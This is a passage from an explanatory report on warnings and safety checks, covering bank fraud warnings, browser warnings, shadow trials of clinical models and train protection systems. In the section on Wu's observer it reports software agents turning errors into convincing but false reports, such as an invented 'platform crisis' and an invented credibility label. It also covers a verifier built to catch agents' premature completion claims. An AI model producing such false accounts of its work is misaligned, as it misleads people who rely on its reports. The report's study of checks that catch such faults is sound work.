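The regulator's behavioural analysis raises the same worry more carefully. Customers who see a warning on every routine payment may learn to click through by "muscle memory", it argues, so banks might do better to warn only about riskier payments. It also suggests warning people earlier, for example on the marketplace where they find the laptop, because they may have made up their minds by the time they reach the payment screen. The analysis draws these proposals from existing research. It includes no new trial and does not evaluate the warnings banks use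 now.

The UK Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (December 2025) covers 506 people who said they had fallen victim to APP fraud since November 2024. In the survey, 83% of UK adults said they would accept slight delays to keep their payments secure. But it does not report whether the victims had seen a warning before they paid, or how they responded to it.

Only 56% of the victims in the survey had reported the fraud to their bank, so banks' own records are incomplete. If a customer ignores a warning, loses £40 and tells nobody, the bank will record the warning as a false alarm that she was right to ignore. Most losses were under £200, so the unreported cases are probably mostly small, but they would still make warnings look less accurate than they are.

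A bank could publish how many warnings it showed, how many customers then cancelled and how many of the rest reported a fraud. None of the reports contains these figures, so the public evidence on payment warnings consists mainly of a simulation, polls and interviews. Akesson and colleagues explain that a live trial would be difficult because fraud is so rare that the trial might need many millions of payments, and because researchers would have to know which payments were fraudulent.

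### What browser records show

Large-scale field data on how people respond to warnings is lacking for payments but exists for web browsers. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded what Chrome and Firefox users did after 25.4 million security warnings, almost all from May and June 2013. Each warning filled the page, and the user could go back or click through to the site.

| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
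|---|---|---|
| Malware: the site may infect the computer | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing: the site may be an imitation | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL: the browser cannot confirm a secure connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded at least three-quarters of the malware and phishing warnings. Nearly all of those warnings were true, whereas SSL warnings also appear when a harmless site has set up its security certificate badly. The pattern fits the laboratory finding that people respond more to alarms that are more often correct. Accuracy may not be the cause, though, because the warnings also looked different and described different dangers.

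The gap between Firefox and Chrome on SSL warnings comes partly from how the warnings were counted. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome warned her again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. She clicks through 50% of her warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, although her behavior is the same. Chrome also blocked some important sites entirely when their certificates failed, so its figures left out the cases where users might have been most cautious. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

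People were also more likely to ignore a warning about a site they knew. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues analysed 3.9 million malware warnings that Chrome users saw in early 2014. Users clicked through 25.4% of warnings about sites they had visited before and 13.1% of those about sites that were new to them. In a separate survey, participants said a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware, so the warning was probably a mistake.

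Clinicians seem to have reasoned the same way when they overrode painkiller alerts for patients who had taken such drugs before. Familiarity is weak evidence of safety for websites too, because attackers can break into a reputable site that was safe last week. Prior knowledge can therefore mislead an operator about a warning as well as help.

Outside advice can strengthen a warning, just as a fraudster on the telephone can undermine one. In February 2013 attackers compromised an advertising network, and Chrome began to show malware warnings on popular sites such as YouTube. News outlets told people to heed the warnings. The share that users ignored fell from 15% to 8%, even though people trusted these sites. The news reports may have contributed to the fall, although Almuhimedi and colleagues could not isolate their effect.

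Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning and tested the result on real users. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* describes an early trial of six versions, which were shown 130,754 times. They varied in images, style and the number of steps to proceed. Differences in design explained a third to a half of the gap between Chrome and Firefox.

In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues then rewrote the message in plain language and changed the layout. They made the button that led back to safety bright blue and reduced the option to continue to a grey link. The share of users who turned back rose from 30.9% to 58.3% in the experiment, according to Felt's slides. After Google released the new warning to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%.

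Felt and colleagues tested the new wording with short surveys and found that understanding of the danger improved little and remained low, so many users were following advice they could not have explained. Akesson and colleagues' buttons also worked by making the safe choice easy to see and take. That may be enough for a customer who is about to lose her savings, but people who respond to a layout will also obey it when the warning is false. An SSL warning that turns back 62% of users turns some of them away from harmless sites, and the adherence rate includes those cases as successes.

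More recent changes address this by showing people how certain each warning is. Google (2024) divided Chrome's download warnings into "suspicious" and "dangerous", with different colours, icons and text. Google reports that users now bypass fewer warnings and heed them more quickly, though this is its own account of its product.

Payment warnings will probably change behavior less than browser warnings about malware do. Most payments that a bank flags are genuine, and a customer who cancels one may lose a purchase she wants, while a web user can usually find another page.

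### The analyst's queue

The payment and browser studies did not test fraud analysts, who probably behave differently because they see flagged payments all day, can investigate before deciding, and are not risking their own money. If analysts resemble the students in the chemical-plant experiments, they should cope well with a poor alarm when they have time to check each case, but not when they are hurried. Confirming this would require a test with working analysts.

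Checking may also be less reliable for an analyst than it was for the students. The obvious check is to call the customer, but a fraudster may have coached them. Susan, one of the victims Which? interviewed, was in a bank branch when a cashier asked whether the request for money was genuine. She was sure it came from her daughter, and the payment went through.

The hypothetical bank's check from earlier flags 900 frauds and 19,980 honest payments. Suppose analysts call every flagged customer, and half the fraud victims insist that the payment is genuine. The calls then stop 450 frauds instead of 900. Among the 20,430 customers who say their payments are genuine, about one in 45 is still being defrauded.

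Analysts may never reach some warnings. Suppose the bank has enough staff to review 5,000 of its 20,880 flagged payments and releases the rest. If analysts review payments in random order, they will see about 215 of the 900 frauds. If they start with the highest scores, they will see about 760, assuming that scores follow the bell curves of the standard model. The order of review could therefore matter more than how carefully analysts check each payment.

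A simple log would not distinguish these unreviewed payments from those an analyst chose to release. To measure how analysts respond, a bank would have to record when an analyst opened each case, what she looked at and what she decided. It would also need a comparison with analysts who did not see the warning, as in the Nairobi clinics.

### Should a customer who ignored a warning get her money back?

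A warning can also affect who bears the loss. From May 2019, many UK banks followed a voluntary code that required them to refund blameless scam victims. Under the code, banks were supposed to give "effective warnings" and customers were not supposed to ignore them. Which?'s *Banks denying refunds to scam victims who ignore new warnings* found that some banks then refused refunds on the grounds that the customer had seen a warning.

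One woman lost almost £33,000 after a text message about a suspicious payment appeared among genuine messages from Lloyds Bank. She called the number in the text and spent an hour on the phone with the fraudster. Lloyds refused to refund her because it said she had not done enough to verify the text or the caller, and had continued despite specific warnings that Lloyds would never ask her to move money to another bank. She had noticed a warning, but the caller quickly dismissed her concerns.

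Lloyds had a reasonable argument. The warning described the fraud happening to her and reached her before the money left. If customers can ignore such a warning without losing money, they have less reason to read the next one. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning people take more risks when someone else pays for the consequences. Banks also object to carrying the whole cost of frauds that begin on social media or by telephone.

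One argument for refunding customers who ignore a warning is that, if the fraudster has already explained the warning away, clicking past it is a sign of deception rather than carelessness. There is also little sign that refunds make customers less careful. TSB, a British bank, promised in 2019 to refund all its customers who fell victim to fraud, and paid out in 98% of cases. According to Which?, TSB saw no evidence that its customers became more reckless. An independent study would be better evidence, because TSB was assessing a policy it advertised and Which? was campaigning for mandatory refunds.

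The regulator's survey offers some independent support. Banks have had to refund victims in certain circumstances since 7 October 2024, but in August 2025 fewer than a quarter of UK adults had heard of the policy. Only 27% were confident they would get their money back if they paid a fraudster. People are unlikely to take risks because of a protection they don't know about. This argument will weaken if the regulator makes the policy better known.

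Liability also affects which warnings a bank shows. If a warning helps the bank refuse a refund, the bank gains by showing one on every payment, even if customers stop reading them. In the Tunic Pay poll, 30% of people suspected that banks use warnings to shift responsibility onto customers. If the bank has to refund the customer anyway, an ignored warning is worth nothing to it, so it has a reason to find out which warnings stop fraud. But a guaranteed refund gives customers less reason to heed warnings, because they have less to lose.

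A rule could protect both incentives if it depended on the quality of the warning as well as the customer's response. A customer who continued after a specific warning, with time to think and nobody coaching her, has a weaker claim to a refund than one who clicked past a generic notice that appears on every transfer. The consumer group Which? argued that banks should show that their warnings work before relying on them to refuse a refund. To do that, banks would need records of warnings and outcomes, which are missing from the public evidence.

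## What can a check run in shadow mode show?

A shadow trial can show how many warnings a check would raise and how many would be right, but not whether operators would act on them, because operators don't see them during the trial. If few real hazards occur in that time, the trial also reveals little about how many the check would miss.

### From live case to decision

Suppose a hospital wants to test a model that predicts which ward patients will need intensive care within a day. At ten in the morning, the software calculates a risk score of 0.7 from a patient's latest pulse, blood pressure and blood tests. The score is above the warning threshold of 0.6, so the result is "warn". The software logs the time, inputs, score and result. The nurses see none of this and care for the patient as usual.

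The next day, a researcher looks up whether the patient needed intensive care. The researcher also checks the patients who scored below 0.6, to find any the model missed. After three months, the hospital compares all the verdicts with the outcomes and decides whether to show the warnings, adjust the model or abandon it.

Hospitals call this a silent trial or silent deployment. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, list what it can measure, including the number of alerts, the positive predictive value, the share of hazards caught and any differences between groups of patients. Repeating the measurements over time can also reveal drift, a shift in accuracy as patients or record-keeping change. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, researchers ran a model that predicted how long children would stay and compared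 its hidden predictions with actual stays, month by month, for 1,052 admissions (*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*).

### What silent clinical trials have found

Live data can expose faults that tests on old records miss. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones have a blockage that needs surgery. Doctors hoped it would spare the other infants invasive tests. On images held back from its training data, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, which means it had a 90% chance of scoring a randomly chosen blocked kidney above a randomly chosen unblocked one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

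The researchers then ran the model on 523 kidneys from new patients without showing the clinical team its predictions. The AUROC fell to 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney.

The new patients were younger, and a larger share of their blocked kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting the model for age and side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main problem was that the researchers had trained the model on JPEG files and the new images were PNG files. When they converted the new images to JPEG, the AUROC rose to 0.85, or 0.84 without the adjustments for age and side. They then retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, in which its AUROC was 0.91.

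A model with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. In the second trial, the model caught 97% of the blocked kidneys but also flagged 46% of the others. These rates imply that it flagged about 366 kidneys, of which one in five was blocked. About two of the roughly 345 it didn't flag were blocked. The model would be better at identifying infants who don't need surgery than at warning about those who do. That benefit depends on doctors trusting the model enough to skip a test when it raises no concern, and a silent trial cannot measure that trust.

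Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as blocked if the child went on to have surgery for it, so the model was partly predicting what surgeons would decide. If surgeons operated on some children unnecessarily, predicting a blockage in those children would still count as correct.

A silent trial can also show that the hazard is rarer than the developers assumed. In 2020, researchers silently ran a model that used chest X-rays to predict which COVID-19 patients would deteriorate within 96 hours. According to *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*, 38 of 375 live examinations (10.1%) preceded a deterioration, compared with 20.3% in the older test records. That change alone would cut the share of correct warnings from about 50% to 31% for a check with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%.

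A collapse like that of the kidney model may be unusual, but smaller declines appear to be common. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside hospital records, reports silent trials of 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower than on past data, possibly because some information in the hospital's data warehouse was not available at the moment of prediction. The paper recommends basing the final decision to deploy a model on its results in the silent trial, not its results on past data.

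Kwong and colleagues' trial ended before clinicians saw any predictions, so it could not show whether the model would improve their decisions. *AI as an intervention* makes the same distinction for silent trials in general. They can measure how a model behaves on live cases, but measuring its effect on patients takes an experiment or another method that can separate cause from coincidence. The kidney-injury alert shows why that effect needs to be tested, since the alert made no overall difference in a randomised trial.

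### Why a useful warning can look like a false alarm

In shadow mode, operators do not see the check's warnings, so the check cannot affect the outcome. Once operators see the warnings, they may prevent the harm, and a correct warning then looks like a false alarm. Poursoltan and colleagues caution that a model's measured accuracy can fall for this reason even when the model is helping patients.

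Suppose the ward model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. In shadow mode, 40 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others need intensive care. The hospital then shows nurses the warnings for a similar group of 1,000 patients. Without the warnings, 40 of the flagged patients in this group would also have needed intensive care, but the nurses' prompt treatment keeps 30 of them from needing it.

| | Shadow mode | Warnings shown |
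|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged patients who need intensive care | 40 | 10 |
| Other patients who need intensive care | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 10% |
| Apparent hit rate | 67% | 33% |

The model is as good as before and has kept 30 patients out of intensive care, but it looks much worse on both measures. A manager who looked only at these figures might switch it off. If engineers retrained it on the new records, it could learn that patients like those 30 are safe and stop flagging them.

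The care nurses give still affects the results in shadow mode. If a nurse notices that a flagged patient is getting worse and treats him in time, the hidden warning counts as a false alarm. The shadow result therefore describes what happens under current practice, not what would happen if nobody intervened.

Blocking an action can remove the outcome that would have shown whether the check was right. If a bank refuses a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent. If it counts every blocked payment as prevented fraud, the check will appear to be right every time.

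One solution is to keep hiding the warnings from some operators, as the researchers did in the Nairobi clinics, and compare the two groups' results. Where hiding them at random isn't practical, Poursoltan and colleagues suggest other comparisons. A hospital could introduce the warnings in stages and compare wards that have them with wards still waiting for them. It could also compare patients just above the warning threshold with those just below it, who should be similar except that only the first group triggers a warning.

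### Fraud and abuse screening

Shadow trials of fraud checks can measure false alarms much more easily than misses. About one in 10,000 transactions at Monzo, a British online bank, is fraudulent, according to InfoQ (2025), so a trial covering a million transactions would include about 100 frauds. If the check missed ten of them, analysts would have to review about 100,000 unflagged transactions to find each one. In practice, the bank would have to rely on customers to report the missed frauds, and many victims don't report fraud.

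*Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a trial that came close to shadow mode, although it concerned misuse of a security product, not payment fraud. Investigators were already reviewing alerts from a set of fixed rules. For five months, a machine-learning model also screened live data, and the investigators reviewed 173 of its alerts alongside 1,925 from the rules. The model's positive predictive value was 9.6 percentage points higher than the rules' (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.7), and it raised 57.6% fewer alerts.

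The investigators saw the model's alerts, so this was not a pure shadow trial. This was useful because the investigators could often tell why an alert was wrong and whether the model needed fixing. The comparison measured only positive predictive value and alert volume. A model that raises fewer alerts may also miss more abuse, and the trial could not rule this out.

### A checker that flagged too much

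Developers have also run shadow checks on software agents. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system in which several agents work on a task. When one of them claims the task is finished, a verifier decides whether to accept the claim. Nguyen and Tran ran a second checker in shadow mode to look for problems such as missing evidence or a task with no clear owner.

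The shadow checker flagged 518 of 2,044 cases, and only two of those flags were correct, a positive predictive value of 0.39%. Acting on every flag would do more good than harm only if the benefit of catching a premature claim were more than 258 times the harm of wrongly holding up a finished task. Nguyen and Tran did not give the checker authority to block.

Overall agreement is a poor measure of a checker when the hazard is rare. In the 1,548 cases where they could compare final outcomes, the checker agreed with the rules 98.58% of the time. But if only two of those cases needed blocking, a checker that never flagged anything would have been right in 99.9% of them.

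The actual positive predictive value may be somewhat higher than 0.39%, because 496 of the 2,044 cases had no comparable final outcome, and some of the flags that Nguyen and Tran counted as wrong may be unresolved. Even if all 496 were flagged, only two of the remaining 22 flags would be correct, or about 9%.

The checker caught both real problems, but this is very weak evidence that it detects problems reliably. A checker that catches half of all problems would catch both a quarter of the time. The evidence also comes from one system and its developers, and most of the main verifier's recorded decisions came from tests and other non-production activity.

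### An observer that stayed silent

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a system with the opposite problem. Wu runs software agents that write regular reports, and they sometimes turn an internal error into a convincing but false story. Once, they read some error pages and wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" that never happened. Wu built an observer to catch such reports. It applies five fixed rules, and if a report triggers one, a language model examines the report and must quote the passage that proves the fault.

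On its first live run, before the official trial began, the observer wrongly flagged a repeated star rating as meaningless filler. About ten of the system's sources used such ratings, so the false alarm would have recurred every day. Wu fixed the rule the same day. The observer then ran in shadow mode for 26 days without flagging anything.

This silence is reasonable evidence that false alarms were rare. If the observer had raised a false alarm on one day in nine, on average, there would have been less than a 5% chance of 26 silent days in a row. But no real faults occurred during the trial, so an observer that could detect nothing would have produced the same log.

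Wu's earlier tests on stored examples suggest that the observer could recognise familiar faults but not new ones. It caught all six reports that resembled past incidents, missed all four faulty reports of kinds its rules did not cover, and wrongly flagged none of the four sound reports. The tests used only the fixed rules, so they do not show whether the language model could have recognised the new faults. But in live use, the model normally examines a report only after it triggers a rule.

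Before reading the log, Wu set three conditions for ending shadow mode. The observer had to be free of unfixed, recurring false alarms, cost almost nothing on quiet days, and have either caught a real fault or stayed silent throughout. Because silence was enough to meet the last condition, Wu could end shadow mode without evidence that the observer could detect a fault. Wu argues that a silent check adds no noise and that a single setting can turn it off. That is a sensible argument for showing warnings but a weak one for letting a check block an action, because people may take fewer precautions if they believe the check works.

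In late July 2026, Wu switched the observer to what the paper calls "enforcing" mode. It still blocked nothing, but its verdicts could now lower a quality score and alert a person. It raised no verdicts in the next 12 recorded days, so Wu reports its live positive predictive value, the share of warnings that were correct, as undefined. A further 56 daily records up to early October contained no verdicts either.

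On 18 August, Wu noticed that a nightly report contained an invented credibility label for one source and too high a credibility rating for another. The observer had missed both faults because none of its rules covered these labels. Wu added a rule for them that day.

Switching from shadow mode to live warnings exposed problems that the shadow trial had not. Shortly before the switch, Wu discovered that the program never loaded the setting meant to turn the warnings on. Shadow mode had worked only because it was the default. On the first live day, the software added verdicts too late to affect the quality score, although they were described in the report as affecting it. The observer's tests had also been writing fake failures into its live records for about two months.

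Wu is open about these failures and published the rules, test cases and records, so others can check many of the claims. The paper is still one person's account of their own system. Wu also discloses that Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped build the observer and drafted the paper.

### When to leave shadow mode

The people who built a check usually want to see it used, so they should set their criteria before they look at the results, as Wu did. The drawback of staying in shadow mode is that operators get no warning of the hazards the check detects.

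Operators need enough time to deal with the warnings. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which develops models for an American health system, looks at the number of alerts per shift and the time needed to evaluate each one, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*. If the ward model gave each nurse 12 warnings per shift and each took five minutes to assess, they would take up an hour of the nurse's shift. The hospital should check the busiest shifts as well as the average shift. If there are too many warnings, the hospital can use the logged scores to calculate how many warnings a higher threshold would have produced and how many more patients it would have missed.

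The positive predictive value should also be high enough to make acting on a warning worthwhile, given the losses from false alarms and missed hazards. A short trial may not show whether it is. Suppose the threshold is 9.1%, as in the first bank example. If 24 of 200 shadow warnings are true, the estimate is 12%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 17%, which includes the threshold. With 120 true warnings out of 1,000, the interval is about 10% to 14%, entirely above the threshold.

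Neither criterion tests for misses, so the trial should include enough real hazards to estimate the hit rate. If there are too few, the developers can add known examples. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for testing a system on deliberately difficult cases, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before it influences care. Such tests show whether a check can catch the problems its developers anticipated, but they don't measure how often it will miss other problems.

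Engineers should confirm that the switch works by sending a known hazard through the whole system and checking that a warning reaches the operator. The gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* helps with this by showing administrators which version of the rules they have saved and which it is enforcing. An administrator who skips shadow mode and turns on a new usage limit directly may block people at once, because the gateway counts what they have already used in the current period.

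Some warnings may be ready to trigger action before others. *SECUREVENT* (2026), a design for monitoring the messages that pass between computer systems, recommends comparing shadow alerts with known incidents before the check takes any action. Low-confidence verdicts would then produce only an alert, while high-confidence ones could slow or quarantine the suspicious messages. This is a proposal rather than a result, and it assumes that the check's confidence reflects its accuracy. A team can test that assumption by using the shadow log to calculate how often verdicts at each confidence level were right.

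A shadow log contains no responses from operators, so a separate test is needed to find out how they will respond. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* argues that a study can predict whether a clinical tool will succeed in practice only if participants are asked to respond to the tool. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes following a silent trial with a study of how clinicians use the predictions, including when they override them or trust them too much. A randomised trial would come next.

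For the ward model, the hospital could show warnings to nurses on randomly chosen wards and hide them on the others. It would then compare how quickly nurses on the two sets of wards treated flagged patients and how many patients needed intensive care. It should also follow the patients the model did not flag, because nurses who come to trust the model may check those patients less often. That change might take months to appear, so a test lasting a few weeks could miss it.

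With a fraud check, the bank would also need to keep measuring how customers respond after the launch, because fraudsters can only start explaining a warning away, as Ruth's caller did, once customers see it.

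## What happens when a warning is made harder to ignore?

Operators generally comply more with a stronger warning, but how much more depends on how designers strengthen it. Requiring operators to acknowledge a warning may add little, because pressing a button or picking a reason soon becomes a habit. Blocking the action, or letting the machine intervene, does more to avert the hazard, but it also causes delays, refusals or unnecessary stops when the operator would have rightly ignored a false alarm.

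### Fewer alerts, or alerts for someone else

Hospitals can try to make an alert more noticeable by removing others. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a US medical centre that kept its alerts about severe drug interactions and switched off those about intermediate ones. The share of medication orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the acceptance rate rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

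Clinicians nevertheless accepted fewer alerts in total. About 61,900 orders set off an alert in the five months before the change and 39,300 in the five months after it. Applying the acceptance rates to those orders gives roughly 3,280 accepted alerts before and 2,910 after. Clinicians were therefore interrupted about 22,600 fewer times and changed about 370 fewer prescriptions. The change was worthwhile if most of the combinations in those 370 prescriptions were harmless.

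Ranking alerts by severity also seems to help. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two teaching hospitals that used the same interaction checks, only one of which displayed alerts differently according to their severity. Clinicians at that hospital accepted all of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other. But it had made those alerts hard stops, which clinicians could not override, so the 100% figure does not show that ranking persuaded clinicians.

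The moderately severe alerts make a fairer comparison because both hospitals let clinicians override them. Clinicians accepted 29% of these alerts at the hospital with ranking and 10% at the other. A slide summarising the results, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, suggests that clinicians were less fatigued because they were interrupted less, but the hospitals may also have differed in other ways. Even without ranking, clinicians accepted severe alerts more than three times as often as moderate ones, so they were already distinguishing between them to some extent.

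Sending an alert to a pharmacist may work better than redesigning the doctor's pop-up. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 articles about drug alerts that prescribers could override. In 22 of these studies, researchers checked patients' records for prescription changes, including those made after the prescriber closed the alert. On average, prescribers accepted 39% of the advice when a pop-up interrupted them and 62% when the advice reached them another way.

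Of the seven alternatives to pop-ups, four sent the alert to a pharmacist, who could advise the prescriber. Two used fax or post, and one relied on prescribers to request a check. Hussain and colleagues found no sign that prescribers accepted more pop-ups when the system ranked them by severity, offered shortcuts for common corrections or required a reason for overriding. Their finding on ranking conflicts with that of Paterno and colleagues, but the review compared a few very different systems and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

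A pharmacist can raise the acceptance rate just by discarding irrelevant alerts. Suppose 20 of 100 alerts call for a change. If the doctor sees all 100 and acts on those 20, the acceptance rate is 20%. If a pharmacist forwards only 25, including the same 20, it is 80%. Patients get the same prescriptions either way. The doctor has 75 fewer interruptions, but the hospital must pay for the pharmacist's time. Hussain and colleagues also suggest that a pharmacist's advice is more polite than a pop-up in large red capitals, and that doctors are used to consulting pharmacists.

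In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians were much more responsive to reminders about helping patients stop smoking when the reminders interrupted them. Postponing a reminder was no faster than completing it, partly because the postponed reminder came back.

Requiring a response may add nothing, however. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested alerts about prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with common painkillers that raise the risk of bleeding. Some clinicians had to respond to the alert, and others saw a commercial alert that required no response. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of those that did not, a difference that chance could explain.

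### A warning that train drivers must cancel

For decades, British railways have required drivers to acknowledge warnings. As a train approaches a signal, the Automatic Warning System (AWS) sounds a bell or chime in the cab if the signal is green, and a horn if it is at caution or stop. If the driver doesn't press a button within a few seconds of the horn, the brakes come on. After pressing it, the driver can carry on at full speed. Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems* explains that AWS does not count as a protection system for this reason.

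The horn sounds the same whether the driver has to slow down or stop. Many main lines use signals that can show green, double yellow, single yellow or red. A driver following another train through a busy area may hear the horn at one yellow signal after another and correctly cancel it each time, while needing only to keep his speed down. The button he presses out of routine at each yellow signal is the same one he would press at a red. This differs from a cry-wolf effect because the warnings are true.

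Of 277 drivers who answered a questionnaire, 155 (56%) said they had cancelled an AWS warning "automatically" at least once. Most of them had done so one to six times, and 2% reported doing it daily. About a fifth of the reasons they gave involved the use of AWS for other purposes, such as temporary speed restrictions, where the horn can seem less important than the signals ahead. The figures depend on drivers noticing and remembering something they did without thinking, so the true number is probably higher.

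Investigators found the same behaviour behind a near miss at Didcot in August 2007. The driver of a high-speed train expected a yellow signal to change to a less restrictive setting before he reached it. He lost concentration and cancelled two AWS warnings in quick succession without checking the signal ahead. He noticed a red signal late, and his train stopped where it blocked a junction, narrowly avoiding a collision with another train.

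A driver may also hear the horn and think it is warning of a different hazard. In 2015 a train passed a red signal near Wootton Bassett in western England because its driver had missed the caution signal before it. RAIB, which investigates rail accidents in Britain, found that activity in the cab had distracted him. The distraction may also explain why he misunderstood an AWS warning that could have alerted him to his mistake.

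The Automatic Warning System (AWS) did not prevent a fatal collision at Purley, south of London, in 1989, after a train passed a red signal. The main-line signals in the area had AWS (Department of Transport, 1990). But accident reports cannot show how often AWS works, because nobody investigates the journeys on which the horn alerted an inattentive driver and he braked.

The Southall crash of 1997 suggests that trains were less safe without AWS. An express whose AWS was switched off because of an unrepaired fault passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing seven people. Staff get used to working without a safety system that routinely fails. According to Brightmine, the operator had almost ten AWS faults a week before the accident, and trains often ran with AWS switched off.

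### Stopping the train

Two years after Southall, a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and collided head-on with an express. The crash killed 31 people and injured over 500, as Wilson recalls in *Taking control*. The commuter train had AWS, but its driver had cancelled the warnings.

The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) removes that option at the most dangerous signals. It applies the brakes if a train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast, and the driver cannot cancel the braking by pressing the AWS button. In 2001, a minister told the UK Parliament that the government planned to install TPWS across the network by the end of 2003. A joint inquiry into train protection had endorsed the plan.

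ORR, Britain's rail regulator, credits TPWS with "dramatically" reducing the risk from trains that pass red signals. TPWS covers about 40% of the main-line network, mostly at high-risk places such as junctions, and the risk from passed signals, speeding and collisions with buffer stops has fallen by an estimated 60%. Railways introduced other safety measures in the same years, so TPWS may not account for the whole reduction. But it is plausible that TPWS reduced the risk, because braking no longer depends on what the driver does after hearing the warning.

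TPWS can still miss a hazard. Wilson notes that it is not fail-safe and does not enforce a maximum speed throughout a journey. At London Bridge station, a driver almost certainly fell asleep for a few seconds on the approach to the buffers, and none of the train's protection systems intervened.

Drivers can also misread an automatic stop, because both AWS and TPWS can apply the brakes. A driver whom TPWS has stopped for passing a red signal might think he only cancelled an AWS warning too late, then reset the equipment and continue. *Justification of TPWS modifications identified in reset and continue research*, from the British rail safety body RSSB, describes a project to design cab panels that would help drivers identify which system had stopped them.

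Unnecessary braking is a problem too. In Global Railway Review's *Better safety, not more safety*, a former railway employee recalls that his company's trains began to make more unplanned stops some time after TPWS arrived, because drivers were failing to cancel AWS warnings in time. Some of those drivers may have seen the signal and already been braking.

A train that stops unexpectedly can become a hazard. Gordons LLP's *RAIB releases publication on collision between two passenger trains* (2026) describes an accident in which a faulty Automatic Warning System (AWS) applied a train's brakes at the wrong time. A second train passed two yellow signals and a red one and hit the stationary train at about 49 miles per hour. The collision killed one driver and injured 162 people. RAIB has yet to establish why the second train did not stop, but the collision would not have happened where it did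 if the AWS had not wrongly stopped the first train.

### A drug alert that was almost a hard stop

The clearest evidence about blocking comes from a trial at two Philadelphia hospitals. Strom and colleagues wanted to stop clinicians from prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients taking warfarin. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both, but some clinicians prescribed them together anyway.

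The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the existing arrangement or to a new alert that blocked the order. The alert described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past it by phoning the pharmacy or entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) reports that clinicians used the pneumonia reason only seven times.

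The hospitals' ethics board was so confident the alert would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to withhold it from the control group. It eventually approved the trial on condition that the researchers check for harm every month. The trial began in August 2006 and was meant to last seven months.

When the alert blocked an order, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 111 of 194 cases (57.2%). In the control group, where the software recorded when the alert would have appeared, they did not reorder it in 20 of 148 cases (13.5%). Clinicians who met the block therefore reordered the drug about half as often as the control group (42.8% of cases compared with 86.5%). Strom and Schinnar describe them as 88% less likely to reorder it, but that figure is the reduction in the odds after statistical adjustment.

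The ten-minute limit probably exaggerates the advantage of blocking, because a pop-up appears as the clinician places the order, while a phone call may come later. A control-group clinician who spoke to a pharmacist 20 minutes after ordering the drug and then cancelled it would have counted as a failure. Pharmacists' advice did much better in the review by Hussain and colleagues, where researchers also looked for later changes.

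Clinicians gave the desired response to the alert most often in the first three months. The rate then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed when the trial ended. A block does not prevent fatigue if clinicians can get past it, and those who have learned how may do so more readily.

The ethics board stopped the trial after six months because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get the antibiotic meant to prevent an infection. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The alerts in this group involved only 52 patients, so about one in 13 had their treatment disrupted.

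According to Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, none of the four was harmed. The board's decision could still be reasonable, because a delay in preventing blood clots or treating an infection can be fatal. Nobody knows whether the alert did more harm than good, because the researchers had not reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to find out how many bled. They could therefore count the delays but not the bleeds that the alert prevented.

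The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the clinician. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, and Strom said this was sometimes justified, for example in patients with HIV. The pharmacist could ask about such reasons, but the alert applied the same rule to everyone, and clinicians had to seek an exception.

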